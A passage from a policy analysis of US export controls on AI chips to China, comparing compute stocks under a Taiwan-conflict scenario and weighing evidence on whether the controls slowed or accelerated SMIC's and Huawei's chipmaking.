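The supply estimates in the previous section show how much China might gain. Suppose the United States and its allies have 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, roughly what Nvidia ships in that year alone, and Nvidia keeps shipping that many each year if Taiwan keeps producing. China would have about 2.8 million on its own territory and add 1.1 million a year from SMIC.

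| Situation | United States and allies, millions | China, millions | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 22 | 2.8 | 8 to 1 |
| Two years later, Taiwan still producing | 66 | 5.0 | 13 to 1 |
| Two years later, Taiwan stopped | 30 | 5.0 | 6 to 1 |

A stoppage would more than halve the lead the United States would otherwise have after two years. But it would not put China ahead, because the processors already in American data centres would keep working. If a lead of eight to one is already enough for a decisive military advantage, China would have attacked too late to prevent that advantage.

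War would also cost China its trade with the United States and its remaining chip imports. It could lose SMIC too if Taiwan fired missiles at the company's Shanghai plant, as McKinney and Harris suggest. If China destroyed TSMC to limit American AI, it might therefore lose its own source of AI chips within days. Thompson himself wrote in 2022 that he remained sceptical about a conflict because the two economies were so closely connected.

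These losses would deter China if it expected to be secure in peacetime, but less so if it believed American AI would soon leave it defenceless. The argument therefore depends on whether AI can give one side such an advantage, and no war has yet shown that it can. Chinese military plans or exercises that treated chip plants as early targets would be a serious warning sign. The United States could reduce the temptation to attack by expanding packaging outside Taiwan, so that it could finish more of the dies made in Arizona.

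### Whether controls slow or speed Chinese chipmaking

Supporters of denying China chips argue that advanced AI takes a great deal of computing power, so with fewer chips China will have weaker military AI, or have it later. Chinese AI companies are short of processors, but the armed forces can take priority over commercial customers, and even one of Huawei's largest systems takes up little of SMIC's output. Controls would therefore slow military AI mainly where the armed forces rely on models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or need as much computing power as those companies do. Procurement records linking delayed military projects to missing chips would be much better evidence of such a slowdown than the troubles of commercial laboratories.

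Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won by themselves. Huawei's HiSilicon paid TSMC about $5 billion in 2019, more than SMIC's total revenue of $3.1 billion that year. After 2020 Huawei had to help SMIC improve. Thompson predicted in 2022 that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would join Huawei as demanding customers. Ng says China "dramatically ramped up" its chip research and investment after the controls, and sees its September 2025 ban on buying Nvidia chips as a sign of confidence. Some of that confidence rested on TSMC's manufacturing, though, because he cites Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, whose processors probably contained TSMC dies.

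| Measure | Around 2020 | October 2022 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by national chip funds since 2014 | 343 billion yuan | 343 billion yuan | 687 billion yuan |
| SMIC's annual revenue | $3.1 billion (2019) | $7.3 billion (2022) | $12.8 billion, at the third-quarter rate |
| SMIC's best process in products | 14nm | First 7nm-class chips | N+3, an improved 7nm-class process |
| EUV machine | None | None | Prototype without a working chip |

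The state raised as much in its third fund, in 2024, as in the first two together, which seems to support the critics. But the third fund has longer to spend the money, and earlier investment was already large. Chan counted another $25 billion from local governments and $8.8 billion of private venture capital for chipmakers in 2021 alone.

SMIC's revenue grew by about 33% a year between 2019 and 2022 and has grown by roughly 15% a year since. The pandemic chip shortage raised the first figure, and both figures reflect sales of many mature chips that the export controls barely affected. Revenue growth is therefore weak evidence of whether the controls helped SMIC make AI processors.

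Technical progress gives more support to the case for controls, at least for controls on machines. SMIC's transistor density rose by about 22% between its 2023 and 2025 processes, while TSMC's rose by about 50% between 2018 and 2020 with the help of EUV. SMIC had developed its 7nm process by 2020, so the October 2022 rules can't have caused that advance.

Beijing had planned much of this before Huawei lost access to TSMC. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and wanted domestic production to meet 40% of chip demand by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Chan reports that domestic production met only 16% of demand in 2021. That figure is higher than McKinney and Harris's 6% mainly because it includes foreign-owned plants in China. Beijing set up the second national fund in October 2019, after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List but before Huawei lost access to TSMC.

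The October 2022 controls largely spared mature chips. By Thompson's figures, China's share of chips above 45nm rose from 23% in 2019 to probably more than 35% in 2022. This growth happened without China losing its foreign suppliers, so subsidies and its own plans could have produced much of the growth in advanced chips too. The comparison is imperfect, because fear of future controls may also have encouraged Chinese companies to buy mature chips at home.

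The two sides often discuss different controls. Forbidding TSMC to serve Chinese designers sends orders and engineering help to SMIC, while restricting chipmaking equipment limits what SMIC can do with those orders and that help. Thompson's proposal to reopen TSMC but tighten the equipment ban follows from this distinction. SMIC's order books and investment plans would be better evidence of whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking. They probably did if SMIC approved its 7nm expansion only after Huawei and others promised it orders they had previously given to TSMC. The critics' case would be weak if SMIC had approved the expansion before May 2020, with enough customers to fill it.
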